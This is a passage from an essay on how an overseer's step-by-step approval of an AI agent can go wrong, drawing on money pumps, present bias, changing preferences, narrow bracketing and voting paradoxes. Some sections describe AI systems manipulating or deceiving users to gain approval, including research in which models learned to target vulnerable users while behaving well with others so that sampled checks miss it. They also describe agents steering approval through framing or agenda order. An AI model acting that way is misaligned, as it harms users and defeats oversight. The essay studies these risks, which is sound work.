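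Still, if each setting has a fixed value to her, some step must be a mistake. As with the professor's contracts, the changes in value from step to step add up to the overall change. She prefers setting 0 to setting 1000, so the total is negative, and at least one of the thousand changes must be negative too. Andreou, Tenenbaum and Raffman can resist this conclusion only by denying that her preferences have to follow fixed values.

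Budolfson (2024) explains in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence* where the bad steps would be. At first, another $10,000 outweighs a little more pain for the self-torturer. As she gets richer, each extra $10,000 is worth less to her, until the added pain outweighs it. The best setting is the one just before that point. Economists reason in the same way about how much pollution to allow.

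To put numbers on this, suppose each setting adds 1 unit of pain and the money at setting $n$ is worth $30\sqrt{n}$ units, so that the setting's overall value to her is

$$v(n)=30\sqrt{n}-n.$$

The best setting is 225, where she has $2.25 million and a value of 225. At 900 she is no better off than at 0, and at 1000 her value is −51. But the first bad step, from 225 to 226, lowers her value by only about 0.001 units, and the worst, from 999 to 1000, lowers it by about half a unit. If she counts pain she can't feel as zero, each of her ratings is off by just 1 unit, and she approves every step. Small errors added up to the homeowner's $12,000 in the same way.

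### Budolfson's questions for Andreou

Choice theory can also explain Andreou's categories, since the fantastic settings would just be the ones near the optimum. Budolfson therefore asks what she would say to people who find that explanation sufficient.

Budolfson also asks what makes it rational to prefer the next setting every time. Suppose a technician sets the dial exactly at the optimum, tells the self-torturer so, and lets her advance once or not at all. She knows that advancing would leave her slightly worse off overall, but it can still seem reasonable to take the $10,000, because the money is a significant gain and the extra pain isn't a significant loss. Budolfson generalizes this into the principle that it is rational to prefer an option that is significantly better in some respect and not significantly worse in any other. He asks whether Andreou accepts the principle or has another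 explanation. An overseer who ignores harms too small to notice is already following this principle, which many people would reject because it would justify every step on the way to agony.

Accepting it would also seem to conflict with Andreou's own view that we should not rationally choose an option when a better one is available, but she argues that there is no real conflict.

Budolfson's more practical worry is that nobody could tell at the start which settings are fantastic. Feeling a pain for a moment doesn't show what it would be like to live with it for years, or what the money will be worth by then. He advises advancing until it is clear that the optimum has passed, and then stopping. If he is right, Andreou may be too permissive, because her view allows the self-torturer to stop at the lower end of the fantastic range, before there is enough evidence that the self-torturer has reached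 it.

In the numerical example, this advice works well. If the self-torturer notices a decline only after losing 10 units, she stops at about setting 330. That is more than a hundred settings too late, but she still keeps 215 of the 225 units because her value changes very slowly near the optimum. The advice would work badly if the harm came on suddenly, since she can't go back. It also requires her to compare her present setting with one well below it. If the agent asks her to compare only neighboring settings, she will never notice that she has passed the optimum.

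Finally, Budolfson asks what general theory of rationality could support a view like Andreou's. He suggests that perfectly coherent preferences would serve people best if they had unlimited time and attention, but that people without unlimited time and attention may do better with preferences that are sometimes slightly incoherent.

### Abraham turns back

The self-torturer has a preference between any two settings, but overseers also face options they can't rank. The philosopher John Broome gives the example of Abraham, whom God tells to take his son Isaac to a mountain and sacrifice him. Obeying would show submission to God, and disobeying would save Isaac. Broome assumes there is no definite way to weigh these against each other, so neither choice is better and they aren't equally good.

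It therefore seems permissible for Abraham to set out. It also seems permissible to turn back at the foot of the mountain, since he still can't rank saving Isaac against submitting to God. But by then he has badly damaged his son's trust, so two seemingly permissible steps have led to a worse result than staying at home.

If the two options had been exactly equal, the damage to trust would have broken the tie. Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, uses this test in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) to distinguish indifference from what decision theorists call a preferential gap. If a dollar is added to one of two pots of ten dollar bills, anyone will prefer that pot. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if a dollar comes with the egg. A person who still can't choose has a preferential gap between the two, so their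 preferences are incomplete.

An overseer who gives every option a number can't express a gap in her ranking. If she rates obeying and disobeying at 0.5 each, turning back will get slightly less than 0.5 once Abraham has damaged Isaac's trust, and the agent will go through with the sacrifice. That avoids Broome's bad result, but only because a small loss of trust decided a question that, in her view, much weightier considerations had left open. If her ratings of such options vary from day to day, the agent may set out on Monday and turn back on Wednesday.

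### Paying a cent to avoid a choice

Gustafsson thinks that rational people can't have preferential gaps. Suppose someone has an apple and can't rank it against an orange. A trader offers to swap the apple for the orange, and then the orange for the apple minus one cent. She may accept both offers and end up a cent poorer, which is a smaller version of Abraham's mistake. But she may also refuse either offer, so her preferences don't force her to lose money, and the trader can't count on making any.

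To build a pump that does force her, Gustafsson first argues that she should refuse the first swap. Accepting both offers is irrational, because she pays for an apple she could have kept for free. If her preferences are rational, one of her choices must have been irrational. It can't be the second, because by then she can no longer keep the original apple for free, and she doesn't prefer the orange to the apple minus a cent. So the mistake was the first swap. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what she does later, so the first swap is a mistake even if she would have kept the orange.

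The trader can exploit this caution with four offers, which she knows in advance.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | Apple, minus 1 cent | She gets the second offer |
| Second | Apple, minus 2 cents | She gets the third offer |
| Third | Orange | She gets the fourth offer |
| Fourth | Orange, minus 1 cent | Apple |

At the fourth offer she could accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer would therefore risk leaving her with the orange minus a cent, so she would take the free orange. That makes the second offer a choice between the apple minus two cents and the orange, and she could choose either. Refusing the first offer would then risk a loss of two cents, so she pays one cent. She could have kept the apple for free by refusing all four offers.

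An overseer who considered each offer by itself would not pay that cent, since it buys her nothing. But later she risks turning down the free orange and then accepting the orange minus a cent.

Oddly, Gustafsson's caution requires Abraham to stay at home because he might set out and then turn back, even though he began with no preference between staying and obeying. An overseer this cautious would not let an agent start anything she couldn't rank against doing nothing if backing out later would leave a loss. Letting the agent start but not back out seems more natural.

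### A rule about rejected options

Thornley proposes such a rule. Someone who has turned down an option shouldn't later choose anything she likes less than it. Abraham could have stayed at home, which he prefers to turning back, so once he has set out he may not turn back. The woman with the apple won't accept the orange minus a cent after refusing the free orange, so she has no reason to pay the trader at the start.

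Thornley also shows that the rule never makes her act against her preferences if she knows all the offers in advance, predicts her own later choices, and has transitive preferences wherever she has any. Suppose she had turned down something better than X, so the rule stopped her from choosing X and left her only with Y, which she likes less than X. By transitivity, Y would also be worse than what she turned down. Everything she could now get would be worse than something she had refused, and with foresight she would never have got into that position.

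*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) proves related results for a similar rule that applies to whole plans. An agent that follows this rule and predicts its own later choices never ends up with a plan that is strictly worse than another it could have followed, even when it is uncertain about events. The guarantee is weaker if the agent looks at each choice separately and applies a simpler rule that ignores the past. The agent's preferences will never compel it to take a sure loss, but it can still take one, as Abraham did.

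Petersen responds to the worry that an agent following such a rule will gradually come to behave as if it could rank everything by comparing the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, its destination is predictable, but it is only carrying out an arbitrary choice and still has no preference for hay. If the agent meets options it had never considered, some of the gaps in its ranking may close, but Petersen shows that others always remain. A model that learns to predict an overseer's approval could easily mistake an arbitrary choice for a preference. If she approves of Abraham continuing because he has already set out, the model may wrongly learn that she prefers sacrifice to mercy.

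### Applying the rule without a record

An overseer can't follow Thornley's rule if she sees only the present options. Suppose one Abraham chose to walk to the mountain from home, and soldiers forced another to go there. Both have damaged their sons' trust equally, and both can now sacrifice Isaac or turn back. The rule forbids the first Abraham to turn back, because he could have stayed at home, but permits the second to do so. An overseer who rates only the two present options has to give both men the same answer. Two overseers who work in shifts have a similar problem. One may approve setting out, and the other, who never saw the option of staying at home, may approve turning back.

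Gustafsson would say that the two men should get the same answer, because staying at home is a sunk cost by then. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* questions why rational people should have to choose as if they had no memory. An overseer can reasonably side with the post for practical reasons. Keeping a record of refused options protects her from losses and, under Thornley's assumptions, never requires her to make a choice she would dislike.

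The record can be short. If she has refused a free orange and an orange that costs a cent, she only needs to remember the free one, because anything worse than the second is also worse than the first. But the record has to list outcomes as well as steps. A note that she "did not stay at home" is useful only if she also knows what staying at home would have led to, so an agent that rejects dozens of possible steps an hour would have to predict an outcome for each.

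She wouldn't need a record if she approved a change only when she preferred it to what she has now. She would then keep the apple through every offer so far and lose nothing. But if the trader offered an orange for her apple, and then an apple plus a cent for the orange, she would refuse the first swap and miss the extra cent. A record wouldn't help her here, because she would have to know that the second offer was coming. In ordinary work, an overseer often can't know which options a step will open up.

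A record of the options she has turned down would stop the self-torturer, but only by making her refuse a step she wants to take. In the example where she prefers the lower of two settings that are at least 150 apart, the rule lets her advance to 149 but not to 150, because 150 is worse than stopping at 0, which she has already turned down. She would still prefer 150 to 149. Thornley's proof doesn't cover her, because her preferences aren't transitive.

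## Approval that changes between one step and the next

The self-torturer's preferences stay the same from week to week. Other overseers approve a plan in advance, then approve a departure from it when the time comes to carry it out. Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency. Ulysses shows it when he hears the Sirens, but it also happens to people under no unusual influence.

### Present bias

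In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Strotz (1955) asked whether someone who makes the best possible plan for using up a fixed stock of goods will later follow it if her tastes and means turn out as she expected. He found that she will usually abandon it, because she gives less weight to a pleasure the further in the future it is, and that distance shrinks as time passes.

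Someone who gives champagne less weight because it is months away will give it more weight as the day approaches, so her approval can change from one step to the next. Caring about a particular date doesn't cause this problem. If she looks forward to champagne on September 26 because it is her birthday, the date matters as much to her in August as in March.

Strotz proved that she will keep to her plan only if the weight she gives a pleasure shrinks by the same proportion for each extra day of delay. A pleasure $t$ days away then has weight $k^t$ for some constant $k$, and the relative weight of two future days never changes. If $k=0.9$, Thursday counts 90% as much as Wednesday, whether she decides on Monday or on Wednesday. The discount $\gamma$ in the formula for Q-values works this way.

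Strotz suspected that most people instead give extra weight to whatever is close. Economists now usually describe this with a formula called quasi-hyperbolic discounting:

$$U_t=u_t+\beta\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}\delta^{j}u_{t+j}.$$

Here $U_t$ is how good a plan looks on day $t$, $u_t$ is the pleasure it gives on that day, and $\delta$ is the ordinary discount factor for each day of delay. The present-bias factor $\beta$ multiplies the pleasure from every later day. A person with $\beta=1$ has no present bias.

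Suppose an overseer has $\beta=0.5$ and $\delta=1$. She can see a film on day two, which is worth 6 to her, or spend that evening packing and go hiking on day three, which is worth 10. On day one, the film is worth 3 to her and the hike is worth 5, so she approves the hike. She also lets her agent buy a nonrefundable train ticket at a cost of 1, since the hike is still worth 4 after paying for the ticket. On day two, the film is worth 6 and the hike is still worth 5, so she approves the film. She ends up with the film and an unused ticket, an outcome that she considers worse on both days than seeing the film without buying the ticket.

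Putting off a chore can leave her with more work. Suppose her roof needs 3 hours of repairs this week, 5 if she waits until next week, 8 the week after, and 13 in the last week before the rains. Next week's 5 hours feel like 2.5, so she approves waiting. A week later, she compares 5 hours with 8 that feel like 4 and approves waiting again. She does the same in the third week and ends up working 13 hours.

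In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin show that even a small present bias can severely harm people who put off a chore without foreseeing that they will put it off again. With $\beta=0.9$, the overseer would still delay a job that grows by 10% a week, and after ten weeks the job would take 2.6 times as long. Foreseeing her own delays would help her with the roof, but O'Donoghue and Rabin find that such foresight makes people take immediate rewards even sooner.

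### How strong present bias is

On average, people are less biased than this overseer. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, by Cheung, Tymula and Wang, combined 86 studies and estimated an average $\beta$ of 0.938 for money (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). People were most biased about things they consume, less biased about effort, and least biased about money.

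With $\beta=0.75$, the overseer would value the hike at 7.5 on day two and would still go. She would stay only for a film worth more than that. With the average bias for money, she would give up $10 tomorrow only for more than $9.38 today. So an average present bias mostly reverses close decisions, and it is more likely to cause trouble when an agent asks her about chores and treats than about budgets. A series of close decisions can still be expensive, as the roof example shows.

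Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, tested whether people foresee their own present bias. For three days, participants chose how many short typing tasks to do for pay, both that day and on later days, and predicted some of their later choices. They chose 14% fewer tasks for the same day than for a future day and predicted a difference of 10%. This suggests that they foresaw most of their bias, although the gap between the two figures could be due to chance. Individuals also differed widely from the average. About 60% of the 80 participants in the main analysis leaned toward putting work off, while others leaned toward getting it done early.

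Strotz thought that people are good judges of their own future as long as none of the dates involved is close. He would trust Mr. Smith in 1955 to weigh his 1960 self against his 1970 self, but not to weigh either against his present self. An overseer could apply this by rating steps well before their effects begin. On day one, present bias halves the value of both the film and the hike, so it doesn't change their order. But early ratings leave out anything the overseer learns later, and they aren't possible when an agent needs an answer within seconds.

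### Preferences that change when uncertainty resolves

Immediate rewards are often also certain, and certainty seems to make them more tempting. In Reddinger's *Temptation* (2025), workers divided 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing once two days before the work and once just before it started. They were far more present-biased when their choice was certain to take effect.

Certainty alone can also reverse a preference. In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. The money was imaginary, but 3,000 was about a month's income for a typical family. Eighty percent of people took the certain 3,000. When the same people chose between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% took the chance of 4,000.

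The second question is the first with both probabilities divided by four. No fixed values for the sums can explain both answers. If getting nothing is worth 0 and $v$ is the value of a sum, the first answer means $v(3000)>0.8\,v(4000)$. Dividing by four gives $0.25\,v(3000)>0.2\,v(4000)$, which contradicts the second answer.

An overseer with these preferences can approve a plan and later withdraw her approval. Suppose her agent bids for a contract with a 25% chance of winning. If it wins, it can use a safe method that earns 3,000 or a risky one that has an 80% chance of earning 4,000 and otherwise earns nothing. Before the result is known, the safe plan offers a 25% chance of 3,000 and the risky plan a 20% chance of 4,000. She approves the risky plan and spends 50 on equipment that only the risky method needs. Once the agent wins the contract, the safe method is certain to earn 3,000, so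 she approves that instead, and the 50 is wasted. She has learned only that the bid succeeded, which both plans had allowed for. If her preferences satisfied independence, the principle that Kahneman and Tversky's subjects violated, winning the bid would not have changed her choice.

Many people avoid this reversal by ignoring the first stage. Kahneman and Tversky described a game that has a 75% chance of ending immediately with nothing. Otherwise, the player gets either 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000, but has to choose between them before the game starts. The overall odds are the same as in the question where most people chose the 4,000, yet 78% of players chose the 3,000. They seem to have disregarded the first stage because it was the same for both options. Someone who reasons this way makes the same choice in advance as she would at the second stage, so she has no reason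 to change her mind when she gets there.

For an overseer, this protection depends on how the agent describes the plan. If it describes winning the contract and then choosing a method, she will probably approve the safe method from the start. If it gives her only the overall odds of each result, she will probably approve the risky one. Both descriptions are accurate, so an agent that can choose between them has some control over what she approves.

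### Overseers whose values change

The overseer in the contract example values money the same way throughout, but an overseer's values can also change. Christiano gave Hugh, his human overseer, only a few hours to reflect, partly because much longer reflection might make Hugh care less about the real world or convince him that he was living in a simulation.

A few hours of thought probably won't change Hugh's values much, but months of working with an agent might. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) extends the standard model of reinforcement learning to cover this. It uses a variable $\theta$ to represent a person's current outlook, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward $R_\theta(s,a,s')$ depends on $\theta$ as well as on what happens, and each action can change the person's outlook as well as the state of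 the world. The same action can therefore be rated differently depending on which version of the person rates it.

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He doesn't want to see them, even if he would later come to believe them. But if he became a conspiracy theorist, he would want the system to keep showing them to him, even if he later stopped believing them. Bob rates the first exposure at −100 and, once converted, each further exposure at 100. If the system adds up the ratings he gives just before each exposure, the total is −100 after one exposure, 0 after two and 100 after three. A system that maximizes this total over three or more steps will convert him.

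An approval-directed agent that asks Bob before each step will leave him alone, because he would rate its first attempt −100. If it is instead rewarded according to his rating after each step, it will convert him right away, because he will approve once converted. Christiano's essay allows both kinds of rating.

Asking first doesn't prevent every kind of influence. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommendation system that shows users clickbait, which attracts them in the moment but makes them trust the system less. A system optimized only for the next click will choose clickbait every time, and an overseer who rates recommendations by their immediate appeal will approve each one. A system with a longer horizon would account for the lost trust, which was one reason YouTube tried longer horizons.

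But longer horizons also give an agent more incentive to change people. In a simple model where an agent can change someone permanently, Carroll and colleagues prove that it will do so if the change raises the average reward it can get from then on and its horizon is long enough. However much reward the agent loses at first, enough later steps will make up for it.

In simulations, AI models have learned to influence people this way. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users, some of whom were open to manipulation. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive these users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behave well with everyone else. At that rate, a random sample of 50 conversations would include one vulnerable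 user on average, and an overseer who checked it would have about a 36% chance of seeing none.

### Whose approval counts

Strotz saw in 1955 that a person whose preferences change over time raises the same problems as a group of people who disagree. He compared her to brothers who share an estate. The eldest decides how to divide the income, but each year the eldest dies and the next brother takes over. Strotz saw no neutral way to decide whose wishes should count, and he thought the ethical questions might be unanswerable.

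An agent still has to act on someone's approval. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman, Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. If her earlier approval counts, the assistant should refuse. This seems to remove any reason to manipulate her, since her later views won't count. An agent that learns to predict its overseer's approval from old ratings and is never updated also relies on earlier approval, whether or not anyone intended it to.

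However, relying on earlier approval can trap a person in old views. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the agent learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories and will try to win him back if he stops believing them. Asking him again periodically might not help, because while he believes the theories he would say that he wants to keep believing them. Relying on earlier approval can even lead an agent to change someone into a person who hates the result. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. An agent that follows his original ambition will push him into writing poetry and keep him at it even after he comes to detest it.

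If present approval counts instead, Alice gets her burger. This respects her current wishes, but the assistant then follows every present-biased reversal. The film on day two wins for the same reason. The problem with Bob also returns if the agent adds up ratings over time, since the agent can raise its total by making him easier to please. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), personalized assistants make a related mistake when they treat a user's current preferences as a fixed target.

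One advantage of using later approval is that people often know more in hindsight. But it also gives the agent the most freedom to manipulate them, because objections they no longer hold don't count. An assistant trained to maximize Alice's eventual satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health instead of helping her eat better, and she would end up sincerely happy with it. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots comes close to maximizing later approval, because people rate answers after reading them, so a model can earn approval by flattering them or hiding information.

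Hindsight can be unreliable even if nobody has manipulated it. *Remembering past present biases* (Bakó, Ertl and Kiss, 2026) found that present-biased people remembered fewer of their earlier choices than others did, and suggests that people may remember their choices as more virtuous than they were. People also tend to care less about pain once it is over. In another of Parfit's examples (retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), a patient wakes up unable to remember whether he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have nine hours of it tomorrow. Most people would hope it was yesterday. An overseer who feels this way could, in hindsight, approve a trajectory over a less painful one simply because its pain is behind her.

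Carroll and colleagues also propose counting everyone's approval. They compare each policy $\pi$ with a policy of doing nothing, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, and allow it only if

$$V_\theta(\pi)\ge V_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every reachable }\theta,$$

where $V_\theta$ is the expected total reward as judged by the person with outlook $\theta$. From the allowed policies, the agent chooses one that no other allowed policy improves on for some version of the person without making things worse for another. This lets it influence people only when all their possible selves agree that the result is at least as good as being left alone.

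The drawback is that any possible self can veto a plan, even a self that would exist only if the agent created it. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only policy that passes the test. The same rule could stop an agent from helping him think more critically if the conspiracy theorist he might have become would object. Doing nothing always passes, so a cautious enough rule can prevent an agent from doing anything useful.

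Carroll and colleagues consider using the approval people would have given if the system had never existed. This avoids locking people into their original views, but it also rules out relying on any improvement the system could make to their judgment. Another option is to use the approval of one ideal version of the person, such as Christiano's Hugh after a few quiet hours. Someone then has to decide which version is ideal, and that version may approve of changes it would later regret, as Derek does.

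Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think counting everyone's approval would often result in inaction. They would let an agent influence people within limits. One limit is that the person at the end must not be too dissatisfied with the whole trajectory, compared with other courses that were readily available. Another is that the agent must not create too much conflict between someone's short-term wants and deeper values. If the final person's approval were the only limit, a manipulative agent could meet it by changing that person, as happened with Bob, so the proposal depends on separate limits on manipulation. Developers would also have to decide how much dissatisfaction or conflict is too much.

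We can't tell from the ratings alone which changes are legitimate. Suppose the agent gives Bob piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories, and he gives them the same ratings as before, −100 for the first lesson and 100 for each later one. Many people would now want the later Bob's view to count. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that changing the story without changing the mathematics can make an influence seem welcome.

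Real changes of mind are hard to classify too. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people in three to five sessions which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. When the same case came up again, people changed their answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the case. Some participants took fewer facts about the patients into account in later sessions. An agent should follow their earlier answers if they had grown tired, but their later ones if they had worked out what mattered to them. Their choices alone couldn't show which had happened, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons.

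## Judging steps separately when their effects combine

An overseer with stable, non-circular preferences can still approve steps that combine badly if she judges each step without considering the others. Economists call this way of judging narrow bracketing.

Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 students to look at two decisions about imaginary money together and then make both (*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, 1981). The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and 84% took the sure gain. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000, and 87% took the gamble.

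Someone who makes both of these popular choices gains $240 for certain and has a 75% chance of losing $1,000, so they have a 75% chance of finishing $760 down and a 25% chance of finishing $240 up. Someone who makes the two opposite choices loses $750 for certain and has a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, so they have a 75% chance of finishing $750 down and a 25% chance of finishing $250 up.

| Choices | Combined result | Share who made them |
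|---|---|---|
| Sure gain and risky loss | 25% chance of gaining $240, 75% chance of losing $760 | 73% |
| Risky gain and sure loss | 25% chance of gaining $250, 75% chance of losing $750 | 3% |

The second pair dominates the first, because the odds are the same and both results are $10 better. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 people each pair combined into a single gamble, all of them chose the second.

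People tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains and take risks to avoid losses, and neither habit looks foolish in a single decision. Suppose an agent manages two lawsuits for a company. On Monday it asks whether to settle the company's own claim for $240,000 or go to trial with a 25% chance of winning $1 million. On Tuesday it asks whether to pay $750,000 to settle a claim against the company or go to trial with a 75% chance of losing $1 million. An overseer with typical preferences settles the first case and takes the second to trial. The opposite choices would have given the company the same odds of an overall gain or loss, but left it $10,000 better off in either case.

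### Real money and larger samples

In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009), Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the experiment in London with real gains and losses of up to £10. Of 53 people, 28% chose the dominated pair and 11% chose the pair that beats it. Another 45 people saw the four possible combinations already added up, and none chose the dominated one. In a representative survey of Americans using large imaginary sums, 66% chose the dominated pair when they made the decisions separately, compared with 6% when they saw the combinations. People who did well on a short math test did only slightly better than the rest.

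Showing people the combined results didn't always help. In another of the survey's examples, 38% of those who saw them still chose even odds of losing $1,000 or losing nothing over even odds of losing $1,000 or gaining $100. Rabin and Weizsäcker had no good explanation for this.

They also proved that the mistake doesn't depend on treating gains and losses differently. Suppose an overseer would give up as much as $20 of expected value to avoid a certain coin flip, but only $5 to avoid the same flip with $1,000 added to both results. Judging each choice separately, she pays $19 to avoid the first flip, then takes the second rather than pay $6 to avoid it. Taking the first flip and avoiding the second would have left her with the same risk and $13 more.

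An overseer avoids this trap if her attitude to a gamble never changes with the sums around it, which economists call constant absolute risk aversion. She then values money by a function such as $v(x)=-e^{-rx}$, where a larger $r$ means more caution. For two independent gambles with results $x$ and $y$,

$$\mathbb{E}[v(x+y)]=-\,\mathbb{E}[e^{-rx}]\;\mathbb{E}[e^{-ry}].$$

With this function, the two gambles contribute separate factors, so the best option in each gamble alone is also best in combination. Few economists think the function describes people well. And when the gambles depend on the same events, as many of an agent's steps do, judging them separately is safe only if she is indifferent to risk.

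Judging steps in batches doesn't fully protect the approver either. *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026) shows that judging decisions one by one can conflict with dominance, and that so can any way of grouping them that doesn't put them all together.

### Apples, oranges and insurance

Someone who avoids the dominated pair may still be judging each decision separately, because doing so can also lead to the other combinations, depending on the person's attitude to risk. Ellis and Freeman (2024), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, therefore designed experiments that could also rule out this separate judgment, known as narrow bracketing.

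In one experiment by Ellis and Freeman, 101 students spent tokens on imaginary apples and oranges at two stores. Students received $\frac{2}{5}(\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{o})^2$ dollars for a total of $a$ apples and $o$ oranges, which rewards a mixture, and they had a table of payoffs. In one round, they had 30 tokens for the first store, where both fruits cost 3, and 24 for the second, where an apple cost 3 and an orange 2. A student who chose the best mixture for each store separately bought 5 apples and 5 oranges in the first and 4 apples and 6 oranges in the second, and earned $15.96. A student who considered both stores together bought 10 apples in the first and 12 oranges in the second, and earned $17.56. In this round, 65 students made the first set of choices or one right next to it, and 24 made the second or one right next to it.

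The other two experiments involved investments and dividing money between strangers. Across all three, *Revealing Choice Bracketing* classifies 74% of participants as narrow bracketers, 13% as people who consider the whole decision, and 6% as somewhere in between.

Narrow bracketing persists even when combining the decisions takes almost no effort. In *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021) offered online workers extra pay for extra work. They presented the same total work and pay in two ways, and average willingness to work differed by 13% to 28% between the two.

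An overseer who judges steps separately is especially likely to undervalue a step meant to offset a risk. In *Too risky to hedge*, Zheng and Zhou (2025) gave 176 people a chance to insure themselves. In one task, a person had an even chance of gaining €10 and could buy a ticket that paid €10 if they didn't, so the ticket guaranteed them €10. Someone who dislikes risk should pay more than the ticket's average payout of €5. Across four such tickets, also with an average payout of €5, people offered an average of €4.81 per ticket, and only €3.95 when the tickets protected them against a loss. People who were more cautious about ordinary gambles offered less for the insurance, apparently because they judged it as one more gamble. Similarly, an overseer may reject an agent's request to pay for a backup because she sees what it costs and doesn't connect it with the risky step she approved last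 week.

### Three projects that nobody wanted together

When the overseer is a group, the steps it approves can form a plan that none of its members voted for. Suppose a town committee has $80,000 to spend and is considering three projects that cost $40,000 each. Maya, Omar and Ruth each vote for the two they like best.

| Member | Library repairs | Playground | Bus shelter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | Yes | Yes | No |
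| Omar | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ruth | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 |

The committee has approved $120,000 of work, even though every member stayed within the budget. Unlike the homeowner, who approved every step, no member voted for all three projects.

If an agent pays for each project as soon as it passes, the money runs out after two, so the agent determines the result by choosing which projects to ask about first. If it starts with the library and the playground, Maya gets exactly what she voted for.

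Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, showed that when people vote on several propositions separately, the winning combination can be the one with the fewest votes. Suppose 13 people vote on three propositions. Three people vote yes on the first only, three on the second only and three on the third only. Three others each vote yes on a different pair, and one votes yes on all three. Each proposition fails 7–6, so the winning combination is to reject all three. No voter chooses that combination, but each of the others has at least one supporter.

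The winning combination may not be close to what anyone wanted. In *A strong paradox of multiple elections*, Scarsini (1998) proved that the winner and all combinations sufficiently similar to it can get no votes. For example, if five members each approve three of five projects in rotation, every project passes 3–2, and the result differs from each member's ballot on two projects.

Brams and colleagues found variants of the paradox in real votes in the US House of Representatives and in federal elections, one of which led to divided government.

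### Majorities that go in circles

The committee could avoid overspending by comparing only the pairs of projects it can afford. But a paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785 affects such comparisons, and Brams and colleagues showed that their own paradox generalizes it. Suppose the members rank the three pairs like this.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
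| Maya | Library and playground | Library and shelter | Playground and shelter |
| Omar | Library and shelter | Playground and shelter | Library and playground |
| Ruth | Playground and shelter | Library and playground | Library and shelter |

Maya and Ruth prefer the library and playground to the library and shelter. Maya and Omar prefer the library and shelter to the playground and shelter. Omar and Ruth prefer the playground and shelter to the library and playground. The majority's preferences therefore form a circle, even though each member's ranking is consistent. If each change of plan costs $500 in architects' fees, an agent that makes every change a majority approves turns the committee into a money pump, which pays $1,500 for every three changes and ends up with the plan it started with.

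When a committee chooses amounts of money instead of choosing among a few fixed projects, circles are very hard to avoid. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, considered voters who each have a favorite plan and prefer plans closer to it. If the plans differ in at least two respects, such as spending on parks and on roads, usually no plan beats all the others. Someone who controls the order of proposals can then move the committee from any plan to any other, with a majority approving every change. The exception is when the favorites balance around a central plan, for example when they come in pairs on exactly opposite sides of it.

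Three years later, *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) relaxed the assumption about distance. It requires only that voters' preferences vary smoothly and that no two voters have the same preferences in any small region of plans. Virtually all plans then generally belong to a single circle, and an agenda can reach nearly any of them, including plans that everyone likes less than another available plan.

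Four votes are enough to show this. Suppose Maya's favorite budget is $100,000 each for parks and roads, Omar's is $160,000 for parks and $100,000 for roads, and Ruth's is $100,000 for parks and $160,000 for roads. They start with a plan that gives $120,000 each to parks and roads. The table gives the distance between each plan and each member's favorite, in thousands of dollars, so lower is better.

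| Parks and roads, in thousands | Maya | Omar | Ruth | Who approves the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 and 120 | 28.3 | 44.7 | 44.7 | (starting plan) |
| 139 and 139 | 55.2 | 44.3 | 44.3 | Omar and Ruth |
| 139 and 62 | 54.5 | 43.4 | 105.5 | Maya and Omar |
| 197 and 120 | 99.0 | 42.1 | 104.9 | Omar and Ruth |
| 4 and 120 | 98.1 | 157.3 | 104.0 | Maya and Ruth |

The parks end up with almost nothing, and all three members are much worse off than at the start. At each vote, two members gained a little while the third lost a lot, and a simple majority vote gives the large loss no extra weight.

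This outcome required whoever wrote the proposals to know what the members wanted, and the members to compare each proposal only with the current plan. If all three had known the four proposals in advance and looked ahead, they would have kept the starting plan. Ruth would have seen that Maya and Omar would approve the second change, which is terrible for her, so she would have joined Maya in rejecting the first.

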